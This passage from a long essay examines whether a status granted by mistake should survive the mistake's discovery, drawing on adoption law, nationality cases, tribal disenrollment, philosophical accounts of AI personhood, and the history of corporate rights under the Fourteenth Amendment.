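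In one of those cases, *Re B* (1995), a Jewish couple had adopted a baby in the mistaken belief that he was Jewish. They discovered the truth eleven years later. Some 35 years after the adoption order was made, the adopted man asked the courts to set it aside, but the Court of Appeal refused. Lord Justice Swinton Thomas expressed great sympathy for him, but thought that adopters' lifelong commitment to their children would suffer badly if the child or the parents could later challenge the order. Lord Justice Simon Brown accepted that the mistake concerned the basic nature of the placement, and that an appeal made soon after the order might well have succeeded. He still thought that helping the man so late would distort the whole system of adoption.

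*Webster v. Norfolk County Council* (2009) is harder to accept. Social services had taken three young children from their parents after a court found that the parents had injured one of them, and other families adopted the children in December 2005. In 2007 new evidence suggested that the injury might have been an accident. That evidence may have been only an undercutting discovery, since it weakened the case against the parents without showing that they were innocent. The Court of Appeal was still willing to assume that the findings had been wrong, and even that there had been a miscarriage of justice, but it refused to let the parents appeal.

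Lord Justice Wall reasoned that the earlier court had acted in good faith on the evidence it had, and that the parents could have obtained the further evidence for the original trial with reasonable diligence. He accepted that adoption policy made it impossible to set the orders aside even if the Websters had suffered "a serious injustice". Lord Justice Wilson added that it was far too late, given the children's interests and the public interest in keeping adoptions final.

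In *X and Y*, an adoptive mother applied to revoke two adoption orders that had not been based on any factual mistake. Two sisters, aged five and four, had gone to live with her in 2012, and a court made the orders the following year. In 2021 both moved back to their birth mother, and one later went to live with her birth father. The adoptive mother wanted to respect the girls' wishes, and the birth mother supported her application. The trial judge found that revocation would have been in the best interests of the younger sister, who was deeply distressed that the law still treated her adoptive mother as her mother. But the judge concluded that she had no power to revoke the orders on welfare grounds alone.

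By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, both sisters were adults, and the power the adoptive mother had asked the courts to use applies only to children. The judges decided the question anyway because they expected similar cases, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary, *In the matter of X and Y (Children)* (2026).

Much of their reasoning was about who makes the law. Adoption in England exists only by statute, and Parliament has had several chances to make adoptions revocable. In 1921 a committee recommended letting courts annul an adoption for the child's sake. A second committee disagreed in 1925, writing that "the notion of revocation is inconsistent with the notion of adoption". Parliament followed the second committee in 1926 and has kept that rule since, with one narrow exception for a child adopted by one birth parent alone whose parents later marry. None of the lawyers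 could cite a case of anyone applying to use it. This part of the ruling shows that English judges must respect finality, but not that Parliament was right to choose it.

The judges also gave policy reasons, which do bear on the moral question. Adopters may commit less fully if they know a court could undo the adoption, and some people may not adopt at all. Adopters who fear losing their legal position may also be less willing to allow contact with the birth family, which has become more common. A third committee, appointed in 1953, had heard of couples who wanted to cancel an adoption because the child had developed a serious mental or physical disability. It thought allowing this would expose adopted children to a danger other children do not face.

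That last example is the most persuasive, because finality protects the status-holder from the people with the most power over her. The claim about discouraging adopters is plausible but less certain. Stephens and Simler took it from official reports and did not compare England with countries that allow revocation. One organization told the court that between 3 and 5 percent of adoptions break down, so the people who might want a way out are a small but not negligible minority.

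The judges also pointed out that, without revoking an adoption, courts can decide where a child lives, limit contact with the adopters, allow a change of surname, or make a second adoption order that replaces the first. The trial judge had let both sisters take back their birth mother's surname. Given these powers, the Supreme Court felt "no sense of regret" about its conclusion, and noted that a second adoption order could have been used in this case. Such an order is little help to the sisters now, because nobody can apply to adopt a person who has turned 18.

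### When a late appeal can still succeed

An English court can allow an appeal against an adoption order months or even years after the deadline if something was legally wrong with the order. It has to consider the child's interests and the public interest in keeping adoptions final, and the longer the delay, the harder it is to get permission.

Some of these appeals succeeded because the original procedure was unfair. In one case, the court that made the order had wrongly believed that nobody could find the mother, so she never had a chance to oppose it. In another, an English couple had adopted a Bosnian child, and nobody had told her relatives or official guardian in Bosnia. These cases are easy to reconcile with finality, which protects only decisions made through proper procedure.

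*Re M* (1991) fits this view less well. A divorced father agreed to let his former wife's new husband adopt the children. He did not know that she was terminally ill, and would have refused if he had. After she died, the Court of Appeal let him appeal late, then set the adoptions aside. Everyone had followed the procedure, so the only fault was a mistaken belief, as in *Re B*. The case differs from *Re B* because the father's ignorance undermined his consent, on which the adoption depended, and because he did not wait 35 years. The judges called the circumstances wholly exceptional, which suggests that they did not want to say how much weight either difference carried.

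In *Re J* (2018), someone had obtained a step-parent adoption by deception, and Mr. Justice Cobb gave permission to appeal three years after the order. Deceit weakened the claim to finality, as it did under the Roman rule about collusion. A person who tricks a court has little ground to complain if the court doesn't stand by its decision. But the adopted child may have had no part in the deception, which is presumably one reason the child's interests still count when a judge decides whether to hear the appeal.

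### Who pays for finality

The main objection to finality is that it makes the victim of an error suffer for everyone else's security. Thousands of adoptive families may feel safer because courts will not reopen adoptions, but the same rule meant that the Websters could not get their children back, even though the Court of Appeal was willing to assume that they had done nothing wrong. Few people would accept this in criminal law. If new evidence shows that a prisoner is innocent, we do not keep him in prison to preserve public trust in verdicts.

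A defender of finality can reply that releasing the prisoner deprives no one else of anything they have a right to, whereas undoing the Webster adoptions would have taken three children from homes where they had lived for years and from adopters who were as innocent as the Websters. This reply probably justifies the result in *Webster*, but it depends on the harm that correction would have done to those particular families, not on the principle that regular decisions should stand.

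*X and Y* is a better test of the principle, since the adoptive mother was the one asking for revocation. Neither she nor the birth mother needed the rule's protection. The rule burdened the younger sister for the benefit of families she would never meet. A defender can say that the younger sister had once benefited too, because when she was five the same rule meant nobody could send her back for being difficult or ill. On this argument, it would be unfair for her to accept the protection as a child and reject the burden as an adult.

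But a more limited rule could have given her the same protection. Parliament could bar adopters and birth parents from seeking revocation but let adopted people seek it once they are adults. The committee appointed in 1953 rejected the idea of letting adopted people apply because it thought the possibility would keep the child from becoming fully part of the family. That might be true of some children. Few couples seem likely to decide against adopting a baby because, 35 years later, the child might ask a court to correct a mistake like the one in *Re B*.

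Stephens and Simler also argued from equal treatment. People who were not adopted cannot cancel their legal relationship with their parents, however unhappy it makes them, so adopted people should not be able to either. This has some force against the sister in *X and Y*, who complained that the adoption had turned out badly, because life with birth parents can turn out badly too. It has less force against the man in *Re B*, who complained that the court was misinformed. Children cannot make that complaint about their birth parents, whose legal status does not depend on a court's finding about the child.

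The objection is much weaker when the holder wants to keep the status and the burden of the error is spread thinly over many people, as in Moncada's case. The Roman practice of letting mistaken grants of freedom stand would have favored him. It would give less support to someone wrongly enrolled in a tribe that divides a fixed sum among its members, because the other members can reasonably ask why a clerk's mistake should bind them forever.

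## The view that living with a status creates new claims

On a third view, Roberto Moncada gained a claim through the life he built while he and the government both believed he was an American. The earlier decisions that treated him as a citizen were wrong and gave him no claim.

This view and finality differ over timing. If officials had found the mistake a month after first recognizing him, a defender of finality could still have objected to reopening the matter, but an infant would not have built a life around a month of citizenship. The two also differ over who controls the protection. In *Re B*, the court relied on finality to hold a man to an adoption he wanted to escape. Growing up as the couple's son may have given him a claim to remain their son, but he could presumably give up that claim.

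### Rights that begin in a wrong

In *Getting Rights out of Wrongs*, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argues that people sometimes gain new moral rights because somebody acted wrongly. In one of her examples, a community builds a school it has no right to build, using scarce public money and breaching the planning rules. Once a structurally sound school is standing, she thinks the community and the school's users have a right to keep it, especially if demolishing it would waste public money or leave them without a school.

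In another example, a university discriminates against better-qualified women and people of color and gives a place to John, a 19-year-old white man. He had no right to the place. But if the discrimination comes to light only in his final year, Brownlee thinks he has a right to finish his degree and that the university would commit a further wrong by expelling him.

Moncada's case involved less wrongdoing than either example, since the officials made an honest mistake. If interests that grew out of discrimination can support a right, interests that grew out of a misread file should be able to as well.

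Brownlee relies on Joseph Raz's interest theory, on which a person has a right when one of their interests is strong enough to put other people under a duty. A wrong can change people's interests so much that undoing it would harm or disrespect them more than accepting the result would. John would have no place to defend if the university had not discriminated, but he has a right to it despite the discrimination because the right rests on his present interests.

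Brownlee identifies three factors that, in different combinations, can change interests in this way. One is legitimate expectation, which others ought to respect because of what they said, did or allowed. John's expectation of a degree starts out illegitimate. She argues that an expectation can be more or less legitimate and can become more so over time, particularly if nobody objects and it becomes part of how someone lives. An expectation can also become legitimate at once, as when an authority gives permission.

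The second factor is personal investment of labor, skill, money and identity. The third is other people's interests. A journalist's right to protect sources rests largely on the public's interest in a free press, and the builders' right to keep the school rests partly on the interests of the families who use it. Similarly, a woman whom officials registered as a citizen by mistake might have a claim to stay based partly on her children's needs.

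On Brownlee's account, time is not itself one of the factors, and it matters only because expectations and investments usually take time to grow. The right to keep the school exists as soon as the building does, while someone who has been slowly poisoning another person for months gains no right to finish.

But people can't grow into every role. Brownlee says that someone who puts on a judge's robe and dispenses excellent justice for years gains no right to the office if the legal system is working. Most medieval jurists reached the same conclusion about Barbarius, the runaway slave who became praetor. Brownlee thinks correct procedure matters less for parents, whose care counts for more than how they came to provide it. Citizenship falls somewhere between the two. A state has good reason to control who votes, but a citizen's home and work are more like family life than like a public office.

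The student's case is persuasive partly because it is easier to let someone keep the benefit of a mistake when taking it away would help nobody. This reason has little to do with what he has built. By his final year, expelling him would not give any of the rejected applicants the education they missed. If the discrimination had come to light in his first week, the university could still have offered the place to one of them, and his claim would look much weaker.

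### Whether these are really rights

Brownlee rejects the objection that these rights exist but competing considerations always defeat them. She replies that a right is hardly a right if it is always defeated. She does allow a proportionality test: an interference must have a legitimate aim that outweighs the right, must actually serve that aim, and must be no more restrictive than necessary. She argues that some rights that arose from wrongs will pass this test and others will not.

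The reply works against anyone who claims that the right is always outweighed. But a critic who wants to revoke one person's status needs to show only that the right is outweighed in that case, and Brownlee's argument does not settle how often it will be.

A critic could also argue that serious wrongdoing in a right's origin prevents the right from arising. Brownlee answers that some basic claims, such as the claims to lead a life and to be free from cruelty, survive even very bad behavior. She adds that wrongdoers who forfeit a right must have had it first. The critic therefore has to explain why an interest strong enough to create a right would fail to create one because of how the interest arose.

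A critic who rejects the interest theory may have an explanation, since on some theories of property a person owns only what they acquired fairly from its previous owner. But this reasoning is harsher when applied to an innocent holder than to a thief. Moncada, for example, had done nothing, fair or unfair, to gain citizenship before officials first treated him as a citizen.

### When circumstances supersede an injustice

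Jeremy Waldron, in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992), gave a different explanation of how an unjust holding can become just. He was writing about land that settlers had taken from indigenous peoples. In his main example, several groups live on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group, out of greed, forces its way into a neighbor's waterhole. Then a drought dries up every other waterhole. The intruders are now entitled to share the remaining one, because they would be entitled to share it even if they had never intruded. Waldron said the change in circumstances had superseded the injustice.

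He claimed that people's entitlements depend partly on current circumstances, so a just holding can become unjust and an unjust one can become just. He presented this as a possibility, and whether it has happened to a particular piece of land is a separate question.

The drought in Waldron's example was unrelated to the intrusion, whereas Moncada's circumstances changed largely because of the mistake. The example is closer to the case of a woman registered as a citizen in error whose other country has since ceased to exist. Her claim would rest on her present need for a country, and how long she had been registered would hardly matter. The claim might also be temporary. The intruders have to go back to their own waterhole if the rains return, and if another country offers the woman citizenship, she would have no reason, on grounds of supersession alone, to keep the first.

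Waldron also argued that a claim to stolen land can fade as the people who lost it build lives that no longer depend on it. This is closer to Brownlee's view, but from the perspective of the person who lost something.

### The Grand Ronde disenrollments

The Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde, in Oregon, enrolled some people in 1986 after a vote of the Tribal Council. An audit in 2013 suggested that this might have been an error, and in 2014 the tribe's enrollment committee decided to remove more than 60 members who traced their citizenship to those people. Judge Robert Miller, writing for the tribe's court of appeals in *Alexander v. Confederated Tribes of Grand Ronde* (2016), held that it was too late to reopen the question.

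Miller relied on two doctrines from equity, the body of law that English judges developed to soften the strict rules of the ordinary courts. Under one of them, laches, a party loses a claim by failing to pursue it diligently, if the delay has harmed the other side. The tribe had known the relevant facts since 1986 and had done nothing for 27 years. The members apparently offered no evidence that the delay had harmed them, which the doctrine normally requires, but Miller thought the only reasonable conclusion was that it had. Witnesses had died, memories had faded, and the members had come to rely on their citizenship in ways that were nearly impossible to undo. They stood to lose medical care, housing, job opportunities and shares of tribal revenue, as well as part of their identity.

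Estoppel prevents people from going back on what they have said or done. It applies when someone who knows or suspects the true facts misleads another person, who reasonably relies on the false impression and would suffer material harm if the first person could now change position. The tribe had told these members for up to 27 years that they belonged. Federal courts apply estoppel against the US government only when it has committed "affirmative misconduct", which means more than carelessness. Miller left open whether a tribe deserves the same protection, but suggested that repeating the assurances for so many years might count as affirmative misconduct anyway.

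He never decided whether the 1986 enrollments had been mistakes. According to a treatise he quoted, estoppel usually stops a person from "saying the truth or claiming a lawful claim". So, strictly speaking, the members did not gain a new entitlement, and the tribe only lost the ability to challenge the one they had. Brownlee's argument would give them a claim even against an opponent who had never misled them.

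Miller's reasons were also of two kinds. Because witnesses have died, it is harder to know whether there was a mistake at all, and that would matter even to a member who cared nothing for tribal life. Losing identity and benefits would matter even if the mistake were certain. Only this kind of reason supports the view that living with a status creates a claim.

Personal reliance does not explain the whole result either. The tribe had kept enrolling family members over the intervening decades, and Miller protected recent members as well as longstanding ones, because he barred any challenge based on their ancestors' enrollment. Hadrian's rule similarly protected children from a late challenge to their dead mother's freedom.

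The ruling may have cost the other members money, since the tribe distributes some of its revenue per person, but Miller did not discuss them. They can object to being bound by a clerk's mistake, but it is harder for them to disown a vote by their own council that nobody revisited for 27 years.

### Nationality that never existed

In Europe, this problem usually takes the form of quasi-loss, in which officials tell people they never had the nationality they have been living with. De Groot and Wautelet explain that the distinction between quasi-loss and loss matters because a state that takes a nationality away must respect time limits, protections against statelessness and limits on retroactive effect. None of these safeguards applies if the person never had the nationality. Relatives whose nationality depended on that person's can lose theirs too.

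When a court annuls a man's paternity, some EU states say that the child loses the nationality acquired through him, but only from that point and only in certain circumstances. Others say that the child never had it, which is called quasi-loss. De Groot and Wautelet object that a state should not be able to escape its duties by choosing the second description. In *Rottmann*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that withdrawing a nationality must be proportionate, because the person can lose EU citizenship too. De Groot and Wautelet argue that the same must be true of quasi-loss.

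De Groot and Wautelet recommend that states try to let the person stay a national. A state that still wants to act should use its ordinary procedure for depriving people of nationality and never treat the status as void from the start. The person should have access to an independent judge and be treated as a national until the case is over. Officials should weigh each person's circumstances and decide separately about spouses and children, with decisions about a child guided by that child's best interests. These steps are meant to protect legitimate expectations, which de Groot and Wautelet think will be stronger in some cases than in others.

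France and Belgium protect such people by letting them acquire the nationality they thought they had. Under *Article 21-13 of the French Civil Code*, as translated by French Business Law, people can claim French nationality by declaration if they have constantly enjoyed *possession d'état*, the apparent status of a French national, for the previous ten years. The article also protects earlier transactions whose validity depended on the person being French. Ulpian protected Barbarius's judgments in much the same way, but a person protected by the French rule can also acquire the status.

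Belgium had a similar rule, repealed it in 2012 and restored it in 2018. The Belgian lawyer Marie Doutrepont, in *L'obtention de la nationalité belge* (2025), quotes the legislators' explanation that the repeal had left some people unsure of where they could live and travel. Officials had wrongly treated these people as Belgian for years, and most of them had believed in good faith that they were. The restored rule expressly covers quasi-loss. It applies to anyone who has held the apparent status of a Belgian in good faith for at least ten years and who makes a declaration within a year after an authority definitively disputes that status.

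This is close to what follows from Brownlee's argument. The legislators based the new nationality on the years after the original recognition, without pretending that the recognition had been correct. Moncada would probably have qualified easily under this rule. But if legitimacy grows by degrees, a fixed period is only a rough measure of it, since someone who has lived as a Belgian for nine years can have nearly as much at stake as someone who has for ten.

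A young child cannot meet a ten-year requirement. In July 2024, Belgium's Constitutional Court ruled on children who automatically lose Belgian nationality because their legal tie to a parent has ended. It held that such a child must be able to ask a judge to undo the loss if its effects are disproportionate. The judge must consider the child's family life, development, chances of staying in Belgium legally and risk of statelessness. The court extended this to children whose parents had established the tie fraudulently. Such a child may have gone to school and made friends in Belgium, and is not responsible for the parents' fraud.

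### The British Act of 2023

Since 1983, a child born in the United Kingdom has been a British citizen at birth only if a parent is British or "settled" there, meaning that the parent lives in the country with no limit under immigration law on how long they may stay. For years the Home Office, the ministry responsible for nationality, counted EU citizens who were using their right of free movement as settled, and so treated their children as British. From October 2, 2000, it required more of these parents.

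Antoine Roehrig was born on October 20, 2000, to a French mother who had come to Britain to work in 1995. He applied for a passport in 2020, and the Home Office refused. When he challenged the refusal, he pointed out that the Home Office accepted people born a few weeks earlier in the same circumstances. According to the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association's briefing *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Bill* (2023), the government eventually replied that it had been right to refuse Roehrig and that accepting people born before him in the same circumstances had been a mistake.

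The High Court accepted this in January 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed the following year. In *R (Roehrig) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Lady Justice Macur (2024) reasoned that Roehrig's mother could stay only while she remained a worker or otherwise qualified under EU law, and that this restricted how long she could stay even though nobody could say when her stay would end. Roehrig's mother could have applied for permission to remain indefinitely, but had not.

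The government's argument put many other people's citizenship in doubt. Hansard's *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Bill* (2023), the official record of the parliamentary debates, includes an estimate that 167,000 children were born to mothers from the European Economic Area between 1983 and 2000. Many of them later had children of their own. One member of Parliament described a constituent who had lived in Britain for 33 years before she applied for a passport and learned that she might not be British.

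Parliament passed the *British Nationality (Regularisation of Past Practice) Act 2023* in June 2023, with support from all the parties that spoke. Under it, anyone who was exercising a free movement right in Great Britain or Northern Ireland between January 1, 1983, and October 1, 2000, counts as having been free of time restrictions on their stay. The dates differ for Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, where the authorities followed the old practice over different periods. The new provision "is treated as always having had effect".

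The immigration minister, Robert Jenrick, conceded that retrospective legislation is unusual. But he said that if these people became British only in 2023, they might have to repay benefits or the cost of health care from earlier years, and their children's citizenship could be invalid too. He argued that they should not suffer for something that was not their fault. The Dominican Republic's Constitutional Court did roughly the opposite in 2013, when it reinterpreted the law and left many people of Haitian descent without the nationality that officials had recognized.

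Jenrick also insisted that Parliament was creating no new citizens, only confirming what everyone had believed. This approach is less candid than the Belgian one because it erases the mistake from the law, but it is more generous because nobody has to apply, show good faith or prove that they relied on anything.

Parliament did not help Roehrig, who was born 19 days after the cutoff. The UK Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2024, according to Right to Remain's *Supreme Court refuses permission to hear case on citizenship*. He had lived in Britain all his life, so his ties there were probably as strong as those of many people the Act protected, but unlike them, he had not been treated as British under a government policy.

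### Time, reliance, official conduct and harm

Roehrig's case suggests that official conduct mattered more to Parliament than attachment to the country, as does a complaint made in the same debate. Gregory Campbell, a member from Northern Ireland, spoke of people born just across the border in the Irish Republic who had lived and paid taxes in the United Kingdom for decades. At the time, they could get a British passport only by naturalizing, which cost about £1,300. They had a long attachment to the country, but no official had told them they were already British.

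Reliance matters less in these cases than one might expect, since Miller presumed it and Parliament did not require it. A person born in London in September 2000 who moved to France as a baby, and never thought about being British, is as much a citizen under the Act as someone who joined the British army. One practical reason is that officials could not interview 167,000 people about how they had planned their lives. But the Act therefore gives some people more than Brownlee's argument could justify for them individually.

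The harm of removal is the most important factor in the Belgian court's ruling on children, and it probably best explains why anyone has a claim. A person who would lose nothing by becoming a foreigner has little to complain about. Official conduct explains why this particular state owes the person a remedy and why other people should share the burden. Campbell's constituents might have as strong an interest in citizenship as Moncada, but the British government had not encouraged them to rely on already having it.

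If this is right, official conduct can strengthen a claim without being essential to it. Brownlee thinks that people who migrate illegally can gain a right to remain once they have built a life in a country, although its officials never told them they belonged. That conclusion is more controversial than anything Miller or the British Parliament accepted. It also supports a right to stay more clearly than a right to citizenship, so someone who loses citizenship granted by mistake might have a strong claim to residence but a weaker claim to citizenship.

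### Concealment and delay

If claims grow with time, people can benefit from hiding a mistake, as Brownlee admits. A parent who has the child during a custody battle has a reason to stall, because each month changes what the child actually needs and makes it more likely that staying is best. In her most disturbing example, a woman kidnaps a girl and raises her well for many years. Brownlee thinks the kidnapper can gain a right to remain the girl's parent, especially if the girl wants it and is thriving.

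Brownlee replies that nobody has a right to begin such a wrong, and that others should step in before the victim's interests change too much. The kidnapper would still owe apology and compensation, and the kidnapper's right need not exclude the original parents from the girl's life. These limits reduce the reward for wrongdoing, but Brownlee accepts that they do not eliminate it. Waldron noticed the same problem with the idea that claims to stolen property fade over time, since it gives a thief a reason to keep the property.

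The objection is weaker when the authority itself caused the delay. The American government knew who Moncada's father was, and the tribe knew the facts behind the 1986 enrollments. If claims strengthen over time, an authority that can check its own records has a reason to do so early, when a correction would still do little damage. Encouraging such promptness is one purpose of laches.

The case for taking a status back is stronger when the holder knew about the mistake and kept quiet. The Belgian requirement of good faith excludes at least some of these people, and the one-year deadline prevents someone whose status is already in dispute from waiting indefinitely. A drawback of the good-faith requirement is that a person who suspects an error may be better off not asking about it.

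Such a requirement is also hard to derive from Brownlee's argument alone. After thirty years, a woman who always knew that her citizenship was a mistake may have as much to lose as one who never suspected it, and her children may need her just as much. To treat the two women differently, the state needs a further reason, such as fairness to people who told the truth or the need to discourage others from trying the same thing.

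## The view that the rights never depended on the mistaken fact

Unlike defenders of correction, of finality and of claims that grow with time, some philosophers deny that the disputed right was originally based on a false belief. They think a being's status depends on things people can already see, such as how they live with it, how it behaves, or what its status does for them. If they are right, a later finding about its hidden nature would not remove the basis for the right.

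Much of this work is about machines. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical family that for decades consults a program trained on its late matriarch's diaries, messages and videos. The program tells her stories and helps settle quarrels, and her great-grandchildren may come to think of it as an ancestor. Suppose a legislature gave such programs a right not to be deleted. Scientists might later establish that the family's program feels nothing, although it behaves exactly as before. Or somebody might discover that an employee of the company that sold it had been typing the answers all along.

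### Relationships, behavior and usefulness

On most theories of moral status, we first choose a property that matters, such as sentience, and then check whether a being has it. Mark Coeckelbergh, in "Robot Rights?" (2010), objected that philosophers cannot agree on the property and cannot directly observe whether another being has it. On his relational account, a being's moral standing comes from its place in our social life. David Gunkel, in *Robot Rights* (2018), drew on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas to argue that we respond to another being before we know what it is, and only afterward credit it with the properties that would justify our response.

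John Danaher defended a different view, ethical behaviorism, in "Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle" (2020). He argued that if a being consistently behaves roughly like another that nearly everyone agrees has moral status, we should give it the same status. He allowed that sentience, rather than behavior, may be what makes a being matter, but nobody can directly observe another's experience, even another person's. Since we accept behavior as sufficient evidence in people, he thought it would be inconsistent to reject the same evidence in a machine. His definition of "behavior" included the observable workings of a brain.

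Leibo and colleagues defend a pragmatic account of personhood as a bundle of obligations, some owed by the person and some owed to it, which communities confer to solve practical problems. A community can also confer only part of the bundle. Courts let people sue a ship when its owner is out of reach, though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognizing it as an ancestor of the local Māori. Leibo and colleagues think it is a waste of time to ask what a person really is. They would ask which rights and duties it is useful to give to which beings, and leave scientists to explain why communities treat something as a person.

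### A being that feels nothing

On the relational account, learning that the family's program feels nothing changes its status only if it changes how the family relates to it. The great-grandchildren might go on consulting it as before, or they might start to find it eerie and stop. An awkward consequence is that if two families own identical programs and only one family learns that its program feels nothing, that program could lose its status while the other keeps it.

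Danaher would ask how the scientists knew. If their reason was that the program runs on silicon, or that a company built it for profit, he would say its behavior is better evidence. A brain scan or similar test for experience would not easily settle the matter either, because researchers would have had to check it against people's behavior and reports. Jilles Smids replied in 2020 that we believe in other minds because they best explain what we observe, so how a thing was made matters too. This seems right in the family's case. A program trained on a woman's diaries would probably write movingly about grief whether or not it felt any, so its words are weaker evidence of grief than the same words from her.

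For Leibo and colleagues, whether to keep the right would depend on its purpose. If the legislature wanted to preserve the family's link with its past, the program can still provide that, and the right can stay. If legislators wanted to prevent suffering, the right no longer serves a purpose and they can drop it. A defender of correction would also recommend dropping it, as would someone who thinks rights exist only to protect their holders' interests. But Leibo and colleagues would not say the program had been mistaken for a person, because on their account, being a person consists in having the obligations that the community conferred.

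### The man inside the chess player

The chess-playing machine that the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna in 1770 is a good model for the discovery that an employee had been typing the program's answers, although nobody gave the machine rights. A life-sized figure in Turkish dress sat behind a cabinet and usually won its games. Before each game, Kempelen opened the cabinet's doors to show the machinery. A strong human player was hiding inside, on a sliding seat that kept him out of view while the doors were open, and he worked the figure's arm from below. Later owners exhibited the machine around Europe and America until the 1830s.

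Danaher's theory can easily accommodate this discovery. The figure had never behaved like a chess player, because the man inside did the playing and it could not move a pawn without him. Under Danaher's theory, the figure would lose any status it had received, though the man inside has a person's status anyway.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have more trouble with it. They could say that the spectators had been playing against the man all along, so nobody ever owed the figure anything. But that makes a relationship depend on a hidden fact about whom the relationship is with, and they hoped to avoid relying on such facts. Otherwise they would have to say that the figure had some moral standing until somebody exposed the trick, which is hard to believe. The first answer is better, but it requires them to accept that some discoveries can show a relationship was not what it seemed.

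On the pragmatic account, a hidden operator need not end a being's status. A corporation can act only through people, and everyone who deals with one knows this. The chess player is a problem because its operator is concealed, and an operator nobody knows about can avoid responsibility for what the figure does. *We the Corporations* (Winkler, 2018) describes a legal remedy for a similar abuse. Courts normally treat a company as separate from its owners, but they sometimes ignore the separation when people use the company to commit fraud. The matriarch's family might likewise want the employee, or the company, to answer for what the employee wrote in her name.

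So Danaher would probably keep the program's right if the scientists were correct and end it if the employee had been typing. Leibo and colleagues could keep or end the right in either case, depending on its purpose.

### Roscoe Conkling's journal

Corporations are also the main real case in which rights lasted after the premise behind them was shown to be false. In 1882, the Southern Pacific Railroad was fighting a California tax. Other owners could subtract their mortgages from the taxable value of their property, but railroads could not. The company argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which was adopted after the Civil War to protect freed slaves and forbids states to deny any "person" the equal protection of the laws. For this argument to succeed, "person" had to include corporations.

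In December 1882, in *San Mateo County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, the company's lawyer Roscoe Conkling told the U.S. Supreme Court that the drafters of the Fourteenth Amendment had meant it to protect corporations. Conkling had been a senator, had sat on the congressional committee that drafted the amendment, and had twice turned down a seat on the Court. He also produced the committee's unpublished journal. He said the committee had changed "citizens" to "persons" to protect businesses too.

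The change that Conkling described never happened, though the journal he cited was real. Harkins, in *The Uneasy Relationship of Hobby Lobby, Conestoga Wood, the Affordable Care Act*, relies on the historian Howard Jay Graham, who compared Conkling's argument with the journal in the 1930s. The committee had used "person" in the relevant clauses from the beginning, with good reason, because the Supreme Court had said in the *Dred Scott* case of 1857 that Black Americans could never be citizens but had acknowledged that they were persons. Graham found it hard to believe that Conkling had misquoted the journal by accident, since he repeated and stressed the claim. Few people could have caught him at the time, because the journal's text became public only in 1914. The Senate had ordered 6,000 copies about a year after his argument, but nobody distributed them.

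The false premise was therefore about what some members of Congress had intended in the 1860s, so people learned nothing about what a corporation is when Conkling's story was exposed.

### The headnote

The Court never decided *San Mateo*. The railroad paid the tax, and in December 1885 the justices dismissed the case. The next month they heard *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad*, which raised the same question. Conkling was no longer on the team, and nobody mentioned the journal. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite told them the Court did not want argument on whether the amendment applied to these corporations, since all the justices thought it did. The counties had argued at length that it did not, but Atkinson (2022), in *Frankenstein's Baby*, reports that their lawyer now conceded the point.

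In May 1886, the Court ruled for the railroad on a much narrower ground. Officials had included the fences along the track in the railroad's taxable property, which California law did not allow. Justice Harlan wrote that the Court therefore did not need to consider the constitutional questions.

J. C. Bancroft Davis, who prepared the official reports of the Court's decisions, wrote to ask Waite whether he had recorded the remark about corporations correctly. Waite replied that he had, more or less, and let Davis decide whether to mention it, "inasmuch as we avoided meeting the constitutional question". Davis printed the remark. He also added a headnote, a summary for readers' convenience, which stated that corporations are persons under the Fourteenth Amendment. Headnotes have no legal force, as the Court pointed out in 1906 when a lawyer relied on another headnote by Davis.

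Justice Stephen Field, a friend of the railroad's owners, had complained in 1886 that his colleagues were avoiding the question. Less than two years later, he began writing as if they had answered it. Harkins counts seven opinions for the Court in which Field declared that corporations were persons, six of them within about ten months. These declarations didn't affect the outcomes, because the corporations lost anyway. Four of the opinions cited *Santa Clara*, but the pages they cited contained Davis's headnote or his record of Waite's remark, not the Court's reasoning. In 1978, the Court said the matter had been settled for almost a century.

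Harkins treats this as a scheme by Field, carried out in public. The justices were less consistent than that suggests. Harlan, who had written the opinion in *Santa Clara*, relied on Waite's remark in a dissent later the same year to say that the case had settled the question. In 1888, Justice Bradley wrote for the Court that the question was still open. Waite may well have reported the justices' beliefs accurately, even though they had not decided anything.

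### How much the deception mattered

Benjamin Kendrick, who published the journal in 1914, thought Conkling's argument had helped turn the Court away from reading the amendment as mainly about Black Americans. In 1927, as History News Network recounts, the historians Charles and Mary Beard went further and alleged that Conkling and another drafter, John Bingham, had planted the word "persons" in the amendment to benefit business. So some of the fiercest critics of corporate power also believed Conkling's story, and it became known as the conspiracy theory of the Fourteenth Amendment.

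Winkler rejects the story and calls it an attempt to deceive the justices, but still gives it a prominent place in the history of corporate rights. He notes that the justices soon accepted Conkling's conclusion. Between 1868 and 1912, the Court decided 28 cases under the amendment about the rights of African Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations.

Harkins finds no evidence that Conkling persuaded anyone. The county's lawyers did not bother to answer his account of the journal, and several justices disliked or distrusted him. Harkins found only one court that cited the argument, in a 1994 case about law school admissions. The dates support Harkins, since Field had already ruled for the railroad in a lower court in September 1882, three months before Conkling spoke, for reasons that did not depend on the journal.

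Atkinson explains Waite's remark by pointing to *Yick Wo v. Hopkins*, which the Court decided on the same day as *Santa Clara*. San Francisco officials had refused laundry permits to Chinese owners while granting them to others, and the Court held that this denied the owners equal protection. Some lawyers had been bringing cases for both Chinese immigrants and corporations, hoping to establish that the amendment protected everybody. Atkinson's explanation is plausible, but Waite made his remark in January, more than three months before the Court decided *Yick Wo*. The decision therefore cannot have influenced the remark, though it can show what the justices were probably already thinking.

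Historians also disagree about how false the premise was. Atkinson (2025), in *The Northern Man and His Corporations, the Southern Man and His Slaves*, argues that the conspiracy theory had some basis in fact, because Bingham, the amendment's main drafter, had corporations in mind. If so, Graham's discovery showed that Conkling's story about the changed word was false, but it only removed support for his broader claim about what the drafters wanted. Conkling would then be like the bribed witness whose testimony happens to be true.

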